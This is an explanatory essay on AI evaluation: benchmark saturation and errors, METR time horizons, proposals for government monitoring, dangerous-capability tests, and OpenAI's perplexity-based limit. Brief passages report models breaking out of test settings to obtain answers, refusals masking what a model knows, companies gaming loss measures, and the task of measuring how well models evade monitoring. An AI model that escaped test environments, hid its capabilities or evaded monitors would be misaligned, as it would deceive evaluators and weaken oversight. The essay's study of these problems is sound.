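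FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, allows a more direct check on secrecy. OpenAI funded it and has access to many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI holds out the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the two groups. On the three easier tiers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions the company had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what a leak would produce.

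Secrecy has another weakness, because models have broken out of test settings to obtain the answers, as Clark reported in issue 466.

### The cost of a harder test

The classic reasoning test is text-based, takes an expert a few hours at most and is easy to mark, and experts do better on it than AI systems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this design obsolete and recommends dropping at least one of those features.

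The easiest way to make a test harder is to use pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. The staff had no proper human baseline, but people in their light trials could finish the task in well under half an hour.

Longer tasks cost more because somebody has to build the infrastructure and run the models for hours. Tasks that are hard to mark need human judges, so Epoch AI suggests using existing ones. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official graders marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance jobs, and people judge whether the AI's output would have satisfied the customer. In the podcast, Burnham said that AI systems were still far from good enough on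 it.

Test builders can also set problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI does this with open questions in mathematics whose solutions a program can check. Optimization tasks are similar, because an AI system that passes the human score on a test like PostTrainBench can keep improving.

Epoch AI's staff expect all this to take more time and money, and their podcast host spoke of benchmarks that cost millions of dollars. AI helps with the work. Adamczewski guesses that it doubles his speed, but Burnham still reviews every open mathematics problem himself. Burnham advises trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest. He also thinks a test is worth having even if AI systems solve it on the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. That is fair, but such a test does not help compare the next models.

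Hard questions are also hard to check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The changes affected 42% of the problems and left 338 in the benchmark.

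Expert mathematicians had written and vetted those problems, so expert curation does not guarantee accuracy. The errors also made FrontierMath look further from saturation than it was. If a third of the recorded answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the easier tiers, scored before the correction, would then have been about three-quarters of the maximum possible score. ImageNet's labelling errors look minor in comparison. Wrong answers may also account for some of the apparent headroom in other very hard tests. In October, Epoch AI told its readers about an initiative to audit benchmarks.

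### Why capability is getting harder to measure

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, thinks their usefulness despite so many faults deserves a science of its own. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the critics' case: benchmarks reward gaming, researchers tune their models to a fixed test, and scores mislead most when they compare people with machines. Statisticians would have locked the test data away, but machine-learning researchers put it online for everyone. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did," according to a text on his institute's site with the same title as the book, and the method produced decades of progress.

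Part of the answer may be that a faulty test can still rank models correctly, as ImageNet did. Hardt's (2024) lecture abstract, *The emerging science of benchmarks*, lists annotator errors and whether rankings hold up elsewhere among the questions a science of benchmarks should study. Many test builders don't do the basic statistics. *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford review of 445 benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models.

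A ranking is enough to choose between two models, but Clark's forecast depends on how fast AI is improving. Measuring that requires a scale on which the distances between scores are meaningful. METR's time horizon, measured in human working time, is the best-known attempt at such a scale. METR fits a curve in which a model with horizon *h* completes a task that takes a person time *t* with probability 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

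The curve works well when a model passes some tasks and fails others of similar length. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people 8 hours or less and are now too easy for the best models. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon should pass 60% of 8-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon should pass 75%. On a suite with ten such tasks, the two models would differ by only about one or two successes.

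Analysts' small decisions matter more in that situation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the statistical model that cut the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier ones less.

Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length made tasks hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise Clark's May essay reports, from 4 minutes in 2023 to 40 minutes in 2024, falls in that easier range, so it was less of an achievement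 than it looks. The later rise to 12 hours was harder to achieve, which helps Clark's case.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November 2026. They concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

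Longer tasks give models some room to improve on benchmarks again, but timing people on them is expensive, and estimates are a poor substitute. Estimates of how long a person would take on one MirrorCode task range from 2 to 17 weeks, a factor of 8.5, or about three doublings. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. At that rate, the uncertainty in the estimate equals about a year of AI progress.

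Open-ended tasks are difficult to score because no program can mark them. In one METR task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results on such tasks depend on the judges, but the tasks cover work that automatically marked tests leave out.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None of the six met the standard it expects of employees, according to a result dated 17 November in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's capability index.

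## Why Clark wants governments to measure AI

Universities, nonprofits and AI companies build most of the tests Clark covers, but he has argued since at least 2021 that governments should measure AI too. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) sets out the full proposal. At the time, Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge and Clark was at Anthropic.

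### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark argue that companies know what their AI systems can do, while governments tend to find out after the systems are on sale. Face recognition and deepfakes caught officials unprepared, although researchers had been working on the underlying technology for more than a decade. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they mostly convene experts, which is slow and usually happens only once somebody has noticed a problem.

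The remedy is for governments to measure and monitor AI. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a particular question, such as how well a system performs a task. Monitoring means repeating the measurement so that officials can see changes. By tracking several measurements over time, a government might notice that AI for attacking computer systems was improving faster than AI for defending them, and move money into defense.

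Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments test systems already on the market for bias, robustness and potential misuse. Governments would also track research through benchmark scores, publication counts and inputs to new systems, such as computing power, data and money. The inputs can give earlier warning than the scores. Officials would set the goals and keep the core datasets and tools under public control, while universities and companies did some of the work. Whittlestone and Clark suggest starting with small pilots tied to a decision somebody has to make, because they worry about a measurement office whose results never reach policymakers.

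Face recognition is their most developed example. In 2018, a project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM then updated its system. The project built on a dataset and method from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In 2019, NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities.

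Both audits were occasional, and Whittlestone and Clark want continuous auditing. If an agency tested every face recognition system on sale against the same photographs each month, a police force could look up the error rate for dark-skinned women before buying. A regulator could catch an update that made the errors worse, which an audit before the sale would miss. A public ranking would also give the worst vendors a reason to improve.

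This is a favorable case, because two photographs either show the same person or don't, and any customer can buy the system and test it. The proposal depends on customers having that access. Whittlestone and Clark say that governments would examine commercially available systems and would not seek privileged access to companies' information. By 2026 that had become a serious limitation. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts that Anthropic published in December include three models from August, September and November that it had not released. The November model scored well above the company's best public model. An agency with only a customer's access could not have tested any of the three.

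Whittlestone and Clark also suggested using SuperGLUE to monitor progress in language, in the same year that Clark reported it solved. A government that followed the suggestion would have adopted a benchmark on which models already scored near the maximum. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to pay for new measures where the existing ones fell short, but they wrote little about how quickly models saturate a good measure.

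### What goes wrong in practice

Two years later, Clark and three colleagues described their own trouble with testing in Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). They began with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Changing the answer labels from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could move a model's accuracy by about 5%. Companies also ran the test in different ways, some of which were known to raise scores. If a regulator required a score of 80, a model that would otherwise score 78 might pass because of a formatting change.

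Anthropic made a worse mistake with BBQ, a test of social bias that scores models from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias in either direction. Some of the company's models scored 0, and the team thought it had made progress until one of BBQ's developers, who worked there, asked whether the models were answering the questions. They weren't, and the score couldn't show this because a model gets 0 if it gives 40 stereotyped answers and 40 anti-stereotyped ones, or if it gives none of either. Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate count of the answers.

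Building BBQ took about two person-years of work, spread across eight people over six months. Getting it to run took one of Anthropic's best engineers a week. The company gave up on BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests, because it was too unwieldy to install and run. HELM, a suite that Stanford researchers run themselves, needed almost no work from Anthropic. But it gave a misleading picture of Claude, because its developers put questions to every model in the same format, and Claude sometimes behaved oddly outside the format Anthropic had trained it on.

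Clark and his colleagues recommended that governments fund the science of evaluation, and preferred one good test to ten poor ones. They wanted more money for NIST, easy-to-install software for existing tests, and regular checks on whether a test had saturated. They also proposed a public safety leaderboard modeled on NIST's face recognition work. Finally, they asked for a legal safe harbor, because a company that tests whether its model can help with weapons might break the law if the model produces controlled information. The safe harbor would benefit Anthropic, Clark's employer, but it would also benefit outside testers, who would face the same legal risk.

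### When a test of danger stops reassuring

Saturation is an inconvenience for someone comparing two chatbots, but it matters more when officials use a test to decide whether a model is dangerous. Such tests often cover knowledge that a person would need to do harm. A model that lacks this knowledge can't help much, so a low score can rule out the danger. But a high score doesn't show that the danger is real, because knowing the answers may be only a small part of making a weapon.

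Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that every model able to do so would pass their test. If 20% of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the chance to 36%. If 90% of harmless models pass, a pass raises it only to 11%, so the officials learn almost nothing. A failure lowers the chance to zero in both cases, but once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule out the danger for any of them.

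A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test even if it knows the answers, and a user who gets around the refusal may then get those answers. Not answering also distorted scores on BBQ, where the silent models did well.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Clark (2025) describes in *Import AI 410*, has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, such as finding out why a culture yields too little virus. Virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. Clark responded that "we should be sweating nervously".

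The comparison with experts is less alarming than it looks because the researchers threw out questions that more than two-thirds of experts could answer using Google, which lowered the human score by design. Clark describes no similar filter for questions that AI systems found easy. He also wrote in the item's headline that there is probably a scaling law for bioweapon design. A scaling law relates performance to the size of models or the resources spent on them, but the scores he gives come from a single model answering questions about laboratory work.

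A top score of 43.8% left plenty of room for comparing models, so the test was far from saturated in the usual sense. But nobody could now cite it as reassurance that AI systems know less practical virology than specialists do. A test of dangerous capabilities loses its main use when models pass the level that officials consider safe, which may be far below the maximum score.

The same thing has happened to tests of automated AI research. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon extends to 60 hours, five times the central estimate. The upper limit is what matters for knowing what the model cannot do. Lowering it would require longer tasks, and timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Anthropic's own tests had also become too easy, so it surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said that Opus 4.6 could not replace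 an entry-level colleague. It later surveyed staff about Mythos Preview as well.

A trial with people measures danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. The result would be better evidence than a quiz score, especially if it showed danger. But such trials take months, and companies may release a stronger model before one is finished.

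### Who gets to shape the tests

Whittlestone and Clark warned that without active government involvement, industry might end up marking "their own work". They also predicted that if governments did nothing, private funders would create measurement bodies to serve commercial interests. An industry forum that publishes guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities at least partly fulfills this prediction, even if the guidance is good.

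Their answer was public ownership of the goals and the data. Anthropic's experience suggests that this only partly solves the problem. When the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, it withheld details of its methods to protect the audit. Anthropic later concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behavior if it had known their methods. Most of the people who know how to get the best performance from a model work for the company that made it. A regulator may underestimate the danger without their help, but accepting it means trusting them not to steer the result.

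Letting outside reviewers see company records is a compromise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability. METR saw some of that evidence and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The review was a real check on Anthropic, but it depended on Anthropic's permission.

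Governments have since taken up parts of Clark's program. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and the United States followed with one inside NIST. According to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, AI companies agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards and best practices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The 2021 proposal did not include these enforcement powers. It is less certain how far the Act reaches inside companies, because some lawyers argue that it exempts research, The Next Web reported in October, and companies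 test their unreleased models as part of research.

Clark is sympathetic to governments that have done less. In an essay in issue 410, he imagines a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a war, a trade crisis and several terrorist plots when someone arrives to warn about superintelligence. The policymaker's overworked staff can't drop anything to learn about AI, so it becomes one more task, and finding new money for an AI institute takes a political deal to placate the groups that didn't get it. When officials negotiate with AI companies, the companies bring more people and have better information. The essay helps explain why governments have been slow to close the information gap that Whittlestone and Clark described.

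### Perplexity as a speed limit

Another objection is that rules tied to a test give companies a reason to game it. A concrete case arose in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that AI companies could use to limit their own progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants developers to agree not to pass a given level until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

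Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, or loss, over *n* tokens is −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

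*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

Perplexity is an attractive measure after a decade of saturated benchmarks. Nobody has to write questions or label answers, and Faisal reports Pachocki's view that perplexity has stayed informative while benchmarks stopped being useful within months. It must have a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among four problems that Pachocki acknowledges. Another is that a perplexity score is hard to connect to any particular danger, so an official who learns that a model scores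 0.69 still doesn't know whether it can help someone grow a virus.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models find a passage equally predictable, and the −ln *p* values add up to 120 for each. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 1.2 per token, while one that splits it into 150 scores 0.8 and seems much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but companies would still have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data, and a public agency could hold that text.

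On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported the idea in a wider call for limits on superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results.

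凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's internal capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between them.

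Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as able. Larsen and colleagues suggest that someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those a probability of one in a billion. That alone adds about 0.10 to its log-perplexity, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Keeping the test text secret would not prevent this, because an agency would measure the loss correctly and still underestimate the model.

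The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

These are good objections to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues think that even a simple limit on perplexity would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI, and that it could be one part of a better system. A perplexity limit also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power. Most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations each to train, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted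 by 机器之心. A rule that applied only from 10²⁶ operations would have missed them, but their loss would still reflect the more efficient pretraining.

Kaplan wants companies to track three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring the first again requires benchmarks, which tend to saturate. Only the companies have the records needed to measure the third, so an outside agency could check it only with privileged access, which Whittlestone and Clark did not ask for in 2021.
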